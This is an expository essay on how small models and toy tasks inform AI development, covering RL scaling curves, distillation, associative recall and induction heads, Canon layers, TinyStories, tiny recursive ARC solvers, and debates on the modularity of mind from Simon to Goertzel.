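Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for this kind of training. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling on the success rate, M is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. This curve levels off at A, whereas pretraining loss keeps falling slowly as computation grows.

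Some choices raised the ceiling, and others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. A short test may not separate the two effects. Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and an M of 1, and the other has a ceiling of 75% and an M of 3. The first leads 40% to 34% after 1 unit of computation but trails 60% to 73% after 100. Khatri and colleagues found methods that looked better in short runs and worse in long ones.

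With a stable recipe, the curve fitted to the early part of a run could forecast the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that run would cost $200,000, and even the part needed for a good fit was expensive. The forecasts also held the base model fixed, so they do not show how well a curve from a small base model predicts the ceiling of a large one, which a developer with modest hardware would need to know.

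### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning using two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model.

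| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (school competition maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and by a wide margin on the hardest maths. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning would need enormous computation and might still not match distilled ones. Part of the difference came from the training recipe. Two months later, ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) reported 50% on AIME with the same base model and half as many steps. That is only slightly above the 47% DeepSeek got with reinforcement learning, and far below the distilled model's 73%.

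The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 28.9% on AIME, about three times the score DeepSeek reported for GPT-4o. This shows that a model of that size can learn competition maths once the right training examples exist. But R1, a much larger model, had to produce those examples, and a small model trained without them might never have learned the skill.

Fine-tuning the student costs far less than training R1, the teacher it depends on. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, its fine-tuning took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $135 in hardware rental. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $7.5 million at the same rate. Once the large run is done, anyone with access to the teacher can make students cheaply. But a group that wants an ability no existing model has cannot get it this way.

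Distillation also makes it harder to say which abilities small models can learn alone. Settling this would require training a small model on data that no larger model had written, selected or graded. Few recent small models were trained this way, because developers often use synthetic text and the web now contains a lot of it. The table below therefore separates models by how they learned. The sizes are the smallest in the studies described above, and better training methods may since have lowered some of them.

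| Ability | Smallest model | How it learned | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | 40 million | Pretraining, then fine-tuning on the task | One chip is enough to study it |
| Following written instructions | 1.3 billion (OpenAI's InstructGPT) | Pretraining, then human examples and ratings | A better method replaced much of the size |
| Exam questions and school maths, above chance | 1.5 billion | From scratch, within a run of 3 trillion tokens | The model can be small but the run cannot |
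| Searching and checking in Countdown | 1.5 billion | Heavy pretraining by Alibaba, then reinforcement learning | The last step is cheap if somebody else has paid for pretraining |
| Competition maths, 29% on AIME | 1.5 billion | Distilled from R1 | A small model can hold the skill, but a large one supplied it |
| Competition maths, about 50% on AIME | 32 billion | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning without a teacher | The skill can be learned from rewards, given a strong base model |

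## Can one ability be studied alone in a toy task or a tiny model?

Small models trained on ordinary text lack many abilities, but a researcher can train a tiny model on text that requires one ability and little else. This works fairly well for choosing between architectures. Training exercises that run on a few chips have correctly predicted several differences between architectures that later appeared in models with up to 8 billion parameters. These exercises are much less useful for producing the ability itself, and a badly chosen one can hide an important difference between architectures.

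A researcher first picks an ability that language models seem to need, such as looking up something mentioned earlier in a text. The researcher then writes a program that generates as many exercises (a synthetic task) requiring that ability as needed, trains a small model of each competing design on them, and compares the scores. Finally, the researcher trains larger models of the same designs on real text to see whether they rank in the same order.

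Training fairly small models on real text, the obvious alternative to a toy task, can give results too noisy to compare designs. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a different random start can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points. Many of the gains researchers look for are no larger. On a synthetic task, by contrast, one design may score 90% and another 5%.

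### One item of associative recall

The most studied synthetic task is associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs, then a key from the list, and has to give the value that went with it:

K 7 R 2 T 9 M 4 R ?

The answer is 2. The program draws new pairs for every exercise, so the model cannot memorise the answers in training and has to find them in the list.

A transformer usually solves this in two steps. In one layer, an attention head copies information from each token to the next, so the position holding the 2 also records that an R came before it. In a later layer, another head at the final R attends to a position that records a preceding R and retrieves the 2. It takes two layers because attention at the first R cannot reach the token that follows it.

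A transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the list. Designs that need less compute for long lists, such as LSTMs and the newer linear-attention models, compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Such a model must fail once the list is long enough. Suppose its memory holds 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, or 16,384 bits. If each value is one of 8,192 possible tokens, it takes 13 bits to record, so the memory can hold at most 1,260 values. With a longer list, some pairs of different lists must leave the memory in the same state. The model then gives the same answers for both lists, and some of those answers are wrong.

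In practice errors begin sooner, because the stored pairs interfere with one another. Simple linear attention multiplies each value v by its key k and adds up the results:

memory = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

If every key has length 1, looking up k₂ returns

v₂ + (k₁·k₂)v₁ + (k₃·k₂)v₃ + …

The extra terms vanish only if the keys are perpendicular, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 perpendicular keys. With 5 pairs and random keys in that space, the interference is about a quarter as strong as the answer. With 65 pairs it is about equally strong, and with 257 it is about twice as strong. The model can tolerate some interference because it only has to pick the closest token in its vocabulary, but errors become more common as the list grows.

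### Induction heads in small and large models

Researchers at Anthropic found this two-step mechanism in models with only two layers and named the searching heads induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from tiny ones made only of attention layers to one with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how much the earlier text improves a model's predictions. In models with two or more layers, but not in one-layer models, this difference grew abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed.

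To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each token's key included part of the previous token's key. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and they showed the abrupt improvement too. Removing the heads from small trained models also removed much of the benefit those models got from earlier text. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, although some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model matched words across translations as well as exact repeats.

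Later experiments tested larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova disabled the few per cent of heads that behaved most like induction heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Accuracy on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 points, close to chance. However, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that learning a task from examples in the prompt depends mostly on a different group of heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads began as induction heads and changed during training. The tiny models therefore revealed a mechanism that large models also use, but not all the mechanisms that develop from it in large models.

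### How much does recall matter in real text?

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much of the difference between architectures comes from recall. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine tokens at different distances with weights that stay the same for every text. The attention models had lower loss.

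The researchers then picked out tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text but rare in training, such as the surname when a full name appears for the second time. These were 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for an average of 82% of the difference in loss. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on these tokens than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

The 82% figure is rough. The share ranges from 40% for a plain convolution without gating to 100% for some other designs. For the 358-million-parameter Hyena model, the paper lists 98%, but its own formula gives about 65% when applied to the published perplexities.

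Arora and colleagues found better evidence that recall was the problem by adding attention to three layers of a convolution model with about 360 million parameters. They applied it only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 11.01 to 9.54, nearly matching the attention model's 9.44. When they applied the same kind of attention at random tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94.

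Gated convolutions showed the same weakness on the synthetic task, which used 8,192 possible tokens and several queries per list. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens, but gated convolutions scored above 90% only when the model was at least as wide as the sequence was long.

### Can a set of small tasks predict loss on real text?

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) combined six synthetic tasks into a test for new architectures. Three were versions of recall: the plain task, one with keys and values several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The others were copying selected tokens in order, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising a fixed set of pairs. They tested 21 two-block designs, each of which took minutes to train, then trained more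 than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on real text.

The clearest success involved the Hyena architecture. The team improved it in steps, for example by adding heads and then attention layers, and designs with higher average scores on the six tasks also had lower loss on real text. The comparison they highlight used 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, which would cost about $37 on a rented H800. Minutes of training on the tasks therefore gave useful information about larger models, but a 10²⁶ FLOP run would use five million times as much computation as each of those models.

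The scores were less reliable for comparing different families of architecture, which is often the more important decision. The ranking on real text also depended on whether the models read tokens or individual bytes. Transformers did worst of the designs tested on bytes, and one set of task scores cannot match both the token and byte rankings.

Hybrids that mix attention with layers that need less compute beat every unmixed design on the toy tasks, by 8.1% on average, and also had lower loss in real training. The best mix used attention in about a quarter of the layers. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in 2025, uses the same proportion.

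### Canon layers, from toy tasks to 8 billion parameters

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu considers associative recall too shallow a test because even very small models can solve it. His five tasks cover multi-step lookup, following many dependencies at once, storing facts, calculating with stored facts, and parsing nested structures. In the lookup task, a model might be given the links T to K, K to R and R to M in shuffled order. It must then output the item three steps from T without writing out the steps in between.

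These tasks led him to Canon layers, which add to each token's internal values a weighted sum of the values at that token and the three before it. Like Olsson's change to the keys, this passes information between neighbouring tokens without using attention. In one version of the lookup task, a 12-layer transformer scored almost zero on four-step questions, while the same model with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. Canon layers also raised gated linear attention, a simple design with a fixed-size memory, to the level of the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet.

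At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, most of these differences were indistinguishable from noise. Allen-Zhu (2026) therefore trained 64 models for Part 4.2 of the series, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. Transformers with Canon layers won all eight matched comparisons on an average of 13 benchmarks. They reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with 25% fewer tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 32% fewer at 3 billion and 28% fewer at 8 billion, so the saving was no smaller at the largest size than at the smallest.

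The linear models also behaved much as the small tasks had suggested. Without Canon layers, gated linear attention trailed Gated DeltaNet by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average, and with them the difference was at most 0.3 points. But the share of tokens that Canon layers saved for gated linear attention fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. Results on the small tasks had correctly indicated that Canon layers would help, but not that the gain would shrink in larger models.

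This is the best available evidence that synthetic tasks can guide architecture research, though it has three weaknesses. One researcher designed the tasks, the layers and the large test. The transformers with Canon layers also used a different position encoding, so the layers may not account for all of the improvement. A run with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a two-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Two far larger open models, Inkling and Marin, have since used similar short-range mixing, but neither provides a controlled comparison.

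One run on one of these tasks takes 10 to 128 hours on one chip, which costs $20 to $256 at $2 an hour. A proper comparison of two designs on five tasks, with four model sizes, three levels of difficulty and three learning rates, would take 360 runs and cost between $7,000 and $92,000. A university group could afford the lower end, but somebody with one chip would have to choose one or two tasks.

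### Why linear models still struggle with recall

Recall turned out to be the largest remaining difference between the architectures in Allen-Zhu's big runs, even though he had left it out of his five tasks. Linear models matched or beat transformers on the standard benchmarks, which mostly test stored knowledge. He then gave the models five sentences, each stating a person's year of birth, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for one of the years. Guessing among the five would score 20%. These are the results at 8 billion parameters:

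| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| 500 | 99.5% or more | 95% to 98% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68% |
| 4,000 | 95% with Canon layers | at most 50% |

The counting argument cannot explain this failure, because each layer of the linear models could store about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. The models had apparently not learned to keep the right information while reading other text, and Allen-Zhu thinks longer training or better data might fix that. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) supports this explanation. In its small recall tasks, linear models could retrieve nearly as many pairs as attention, but those with gates learned more slowly. A proof about memory size is therefore a poor guide to where a real model will fail, since the model may recall far less than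 its memory allows.

### Fluent English from ten million parameters

To study natural language in a simpler form, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about two million short stories for *TinyStories* (2023), using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old knows. Most prompts required a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words to keep the stories varied. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, learned to write several paragraphs of fluent, mostly consistent English. The smallest GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters and was trained on web text, could rarely stay coherent for long.

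Eldan and Li used GPT-4's grades of the stories to see which abilities needed a larger model. Grammar appeared in smaller models than the ability to keep a story consistent. Models with one layer struggled to follow instructions about what a story should contain, but models with two layers followed them fairly well. A researcher can train such a model in about a day on one chip, so studying how language ability develops in this way takes little compute.

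The restricted vocabulary limits what the experiment can show. The stories omit most adult words and the facts that go with them, so a model trained on nothing else cannot answer a question about chemistry or summarise a news report. Grammar and simple consistency evidently need few parameters, but this is little evidence of how small a general model could be. Larger models also wrote all the training text, so the experiment is another case of distillation.

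The stories may have been easy to learn because they were repetitive, rather than because their words were simple. In *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025), Ivan Lee and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick generated texts with similar structure but different reading levels, and small models learned about as well from adult language. How often short sequences of words recurred predicted learning better than reading level did. If this holds, researchers could build toy datasets in adult language too, but the models would still be learning from text far more repetitive than the web.

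### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

Two tiny models attracted attention in 2025 by beating much larger ones on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and uses two small networks, one updating more often than the other, an idea borrowed from the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

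TRM starts with a draft answer and a block of intermediate numbers. The network updates the numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the updated numbers to revise the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so a very small network can perform a long calculation.

TRM's scores beat those of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but large general models have since moved far ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July 2026 scores for Claude Opus 5. The best recursive model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) improved on TRM but was still weak on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

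| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, on hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Best model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* | not comparable | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The puzzle sets differ, so small differences between rows mean little. HRM's developers had reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. The 32% comes from the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark and tested HRM on its private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the team's latest contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winning systems can run offline, so solving these puzzles no longer requires access to a company's model.

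In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested HRM with parts removed or replaced. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-speed design. The outer loop, which feeds each answer back for another revision, made a large difference, especially in training. Most of the score came from training on the test puzzles' own example pairs, along with recoloured and rotated copies of them. Training on other puzzles helped little.

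TRM also depends on having trained on the puzzles it will face. Each puzzle has its own learned label, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that accuracy fell to zero when the label was blank or random. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points. The model reached most of its accuracy after the first cycle of revision.

Recursion matters more for some other puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* reports that recursive models clearly beat a non-recursive one on Sudoku and mazes, while the non-recursive one was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. Even on Sudoku, recursive models can be unreliable. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM could fail a puzzle with a single empty cell, although changes to its training and use raised its accuracy on very hard Sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9%.

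None of these results shows a tiny model learning a general ability to reason. To solve an unfamiliar ARC puzzle, TRM first needs more training on that puzzle's examples, and neither model handles language. Reusing the same layers does seem to work in larger language models too. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that pass text through the same layers several times. They report results comparable to those of ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. To investigate why, they used two of Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks and found that looping helped the models use stored facts but not store more of them. But they trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, which for the larger model takes more than 10²³ FLOP even without counting the repeated passes.

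### How a toy task can mislead

A task can be too easy to show how designs differ. Before *Zoology*, researchers usually tested recall with one query at the end of the list and fewer than 50 possible tokens. Gated convolutions got perfect scores, so they seemed as good at recall as attention. When there are fewer tokens than model dimensions, every key can have its own perpendicular direction, which avoids the interference that occurs in real text. Arora and colleagues exposed the difference by using thousands of tokens and several queries at varying positions. The memorisation task in Poli's set also failed to separate the designs, which all scored about the same, and the results did not help to predict loss. A sensible precaution is to try a new task first on two designs already known to differ in real training.

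A model may also pass a test by using a shortcut. In a popular test of long-context recall, the model has to find one artificial sentence containing a "magic number" in a long stretch of ordinary text. Because that sentence stands out, a model can learn to store whatever looks unusual. Allen-Zhu's linear models scored at least 99.4% on this test with 500 tokens of text, and two of the 8-billion-parameter ones were perfect on one version with 8,000 tokens. When the fact was a year of birth in a plain sentence, the same models often failed to recall it within 2,000 tokens.

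Finally, real text may rarely require the ability by itself. Allen-Zhu's small models learned multi-step lookup because nearly every training example required it, and transformers learned it faster than linear models. He gave his large models a two-step version in seven sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for one of the unstated years. Nearly all the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when he added 500 unrelated tokens.

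The large runs therefore could not confirm or refute the predicted advantage of transformers at multi-step lookup. That advantage might appear only with more training, as some emergent abilities do, or only with different data. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple two-step examples into pretraining from early on, but he has not yet tested this at this scale because all 64 models trained on the same filtered and rewritten web text.

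## Why might the parts of a mind be separable, or not?

A toy recall task is useful only if recall is a fairly distinct part of what a full-sized model does. Researchers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether intelligence has distinct parts. Their arguments make it plausible that people can describe parts of a mind separately, and that some of these parts have their own mechanisms. Support is much weaker for the claims that matter most to a developer with little hardware, which are that they can train most parts alone and can tell whether a part is any good before the rest exists.

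### Four meanings of "separable"

People who disagree about whether the parts of a mind are separable often mean different things by "separable". The table applies four meanings to the example of recall in a language model, using the evidence on induction heads and toy tasks.

| Separable in | What it means | Does it hold for recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | People can say what the part does without describing the rest | Yes: given a key, return the value that came with it |
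| Mechanism | Distinct machinery does the job, and damage to it affects mainly that job | Partly: induction heads do much of it, but other heads develop from them |
| Training | A developer can train the part alone, join it to the rest and keep most of its performance | No: each new language model learns recall again |
| Evaluation | The part's score alone predicts how much it will add to the whole | Partly: recall tests predicted some differences between architectures |

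Someone choosing between two architectures needs to be able to evaluate the parts separately, but not to train them separately, because the small test models will be discarded. Someone building a memory module to install in a finished system needs to be able to do both. A clear description of the parts is not enough for either purpose, although a diagram with a box for each faculty can easily make it seem enough.

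### Why complex systems tend to have parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known argument that complex systems come in parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 pieces each and are often interrupted by phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only the group he is working on.

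If a watchmaker has a chance p of being interrupted while adding each piece, finishing an assembly of n pieces takes an average of ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p additions. Tempus has to finish one assembly of 1,000 pieces, and Hora 111 assemblies of ten.

| Chance of interruption per piece | Additions by Tempus | Additions by Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |

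At a 1% chance of interruption, Hora is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's figure is 4,000 because he counts five pieces of work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts reach all ten pieces. This error doesn't affect the argument. The last row shows that dividing the work is slightly slower when interruptions are rare.

Simon assumes that complex systems form step by step, with frequent disruption, and that they form far faster if the steps produce stable intermediate forms. He concludes that most of the complex systems we find will consist of subsystems made of smaller subsystems. This argument is persuasive for organisms, and so for brains, but much less so for neural networks, because training adjusts all the parameters together and never has to assemble finished pieces. Even in a brain, the stable pieces could be cells or small circuits, and Simon gives no reason to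 expect them to match what we call memory or planning.

The argument applies better to the people who build AI than to the networks they train. A team that has to start again after every failed experiment is like Tempus. To work like Hora, it must be able to tell when a part is finished. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. Opening it by trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The clicks make it possible to check each dial separately, which is separability in evaluation. Much of the dispute over general AI is about whether its parts can be checked this way.

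Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between facing cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 0.01. After two hours, less than 2% of a temperature difference within a room remains, but 96% of the difference between the rooms does, and about 15% of that is left after four days.

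Each room behaves almost as if it were alone in the short run, and in the long run responds only to the other room's average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. For a developer, the equivalent is a narrow interface. If a planner depends only on the records a memory returns, not on how the memory found them, one team can build the memory while another builds the planner.

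Simon admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thinks such systems are common in nature. He also allows that people may mainly notice such systems because the others are too hard to understand. He mentions an exception that matters for minds. An economy is nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

### The part that connects to everything

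The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the part of the mind that does the reasoning is such an exception. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he lists several features of a module, such as speed and a narrow subject matter, but the essential one is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated process uses only its own limited store of information, whatever the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

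Fodor argues that perception and the early stages of understanding language are encapsulated in this way, but that deciding what to believe is not. Evidence for a belief can come from anywhere, so a fact about botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. How well a belief is supported also depends on all one's other beliefs, for instance on whether an alternative would make the overall picture simpler. He concludes that scientists can study these input systems one at a time, but he is pessimistic about their chances of understanding central reasoning at all.

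If Fodor is right, then, a team could develop speech recognition alone, but the ability that makes a system general has no obvious parts to develop separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, the later writers Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that the whole mind is modular, while evolutionary psychologists generally define a module more loosely than Fodor did. The looser definition makes the claim that the whole mind is modular easier to defend but less useful here. A module that draws on information from all over the mind may well be a distinct mechanism, but nobody could test it properly without the rest of the mind.

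Large language models show that developers could make progress in building general reasoning without first understanding it, which Fodor was pessimistic about. The models weigh evidence from anywhere in a long text, though their developers had not worked out beforehand how such reasoning should go. But they do not show that general reasoning divides into parts. Attention lets each token draw on every earlier one, which is roughly the kind of broad access to information that Fodor thought general reasoning needs.

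Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed dividing up the whole system, reasoning included. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asks how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and people do. His starting point is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, apparently because years of observation have already taught them how the world behaves. A system with a learned model of the world could try out actions in the model before taking them. He concludes that developers should build the system around such a model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

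- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what could happen next.
- The cost module scores how bad a state is. It has a fixed part for immediate harm and a trainable part, the critic, that predicts future harm.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
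- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun's design describes the modules as separate parts, and they would also work as separate parts if someone built the system as drawn, but they need not be trained separately. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in the module's input would alter the result. Developers can then pass corrections from the cost module back through the others and train several modules together.

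The world model also shows why a module's own score can be useless. LeCun wants it to predict an abstract summary of the next stretch of video, leaving out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. If the program that produces these summaries made them all identical, the model could predict them perfectly and still be worthless. To prevent this, researchers add terms to the training loss that force the summaries to vary and to carry information. Even so, they normally judge the result by how well another system performs a task with it.

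Perception and the world model have had the most success so far. In 2023 Meta's I-JEPA learned to summarise images in under 72 hours on 16 chips, which would cost about $2,300 at $2 per chip-hour. V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a better test of separate training. Meta's researchers trained its perception module on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a world model on top of it that takes a robot's actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the robot video then picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

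The experiment shows that a perception module can be trained first and joined to a world model later, at least for simple object handling, and that the second step needs little data. But the researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well, and this sensitivity to placement is the sort of fault one would expect at an interface. They also supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the cup in the gripper, so people did some of the work that a higher-level planner would have to do.

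Separate training may not be necessary at this scale. LeWorldModel (2026), by LeCun and several colleagues, trains perception and the world model together. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours. On simple simulated tasks, it was competitive with systems that rely on a large pretrained perception module.

These results provide little evidence about the configurator, which VentureBeat described as the key to making one architecture handle many tasks. In 2022, Meta AI listed how to build and train it as an open problem, along with how to train the critic and how to use the short-term memory. Like consumption in Simon's economy, the configurator is linked to nearly everything else, so a developer would learn very little by testing it without the other modules. LeCun's design may have put much of what Fodor thought indivisible into this one module.

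### Results that do not add up

Even if a mind has parts, studying them one at a time may not lead to an understanding of the whole. Allen Newell, who worked with Simon on early AI programs, raised this worry in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), a commentary on psychology experiments he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had investigated and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel. He doubted that another thirty years of equally good papers would produce a theory of the mind.

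Newell starts from the fact that one person can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the task. Most experiments isolate a mechanism or two but don't specify what he calls the control structure, which determines which operations happen and in what order. Similarly, knowing that a programming language has addition and square roots isn't enough to work out what programs are possible. Without the control structure, the question stays open, because someone can always explain an old result by a method nobody had thought of.

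AI researchers have the same trouble. For example, linear models passed the "magic number" test, probably by storing whatever looked unusual. Researchers would have caught this early if they had followed Newell's rule that experimenters must know which method their subject is using.

Newell did not object to small experiments in themselves, and he praised a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau wrote a model of the whole process with half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory. He measured each quantity in its own small study, instead of choosing values that made the model fit the overall times. He could combine the results because he already had a model of how the pieces fit together. Developers of general AI have no such agreed model, which is a good reason to distrust a plan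 that leaves integration until the end.

Newell also proposed building one program that could perform many different experimental tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a blog post about the paper, notes that he pursued this with Soar, a general problem-solving architecture, until his death in 1992. He was more positive about AI than about psychology, because new AI programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more.

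In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody understands human intelligence well enough to divide it correctly, and that even someone who knew the right pieces would not know the right interfaces between them. He imagines flight researchers from the 1890s who ride on a Boeing 747 and then try to copy what they saw, down to the seats and windows. A researcher who works on one piece alone has to invent its inputs, and may leave out the hardest part of the problem by doing so. For example, a planning program might be given the fact that a person can sit or stand on a chair. The researcher has then already done the difficult step, which is picking out those facts from everything visible in a room.

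Brooks concluded that researchers should build simple but complete creatures, with real sensors and real movement, and add abilities one layer at a time. In one of his robots, the first layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. He divides the system into activities, each with its own path from sensing to action. A researcher can still develop a layer cheaply this way, but has to test it in a working robot.

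Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that an agent doesn't need a robot body to act in a real environment, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. He added that experiments with software agents take less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots. The success of coding agents suggests he was right.

Brooks also expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple once a creature could move and sense, since evolution had spent far longer on movement and perception. AI has developed in the opposite order, with language models proving difficult theorems while robots still struggle to handle boxes. This is strong evidence against his order of development, but not against his advice to test complete systems. The series of small models used to derive scaling laws arguably follows that advice, because each model, however weak, does the same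 job as the large one.

### Would a partly built mind look like a failure?

Some researchers expect the parts of a general AI to do badly until nearly all of them are in place. The best-known advocate of this view is Ben Goertzel, who leads OpenCog, a project to build general AI from several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. He uses the term "cognitive synergy" for the way such processes help one another past bottlenecks. For example, a logical reasoner facing millions of possible next steps might use memories of similar problems to pick a few worth trying.

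Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine a system that needs ten components. With all ten it has human-level intelligence, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They then add a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", that for any given task, a much simpler program built only for that task will beat the six-component system. This could be true because a component that has to cooperate with many others is more complicated and harder to build than one that works alone. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog.

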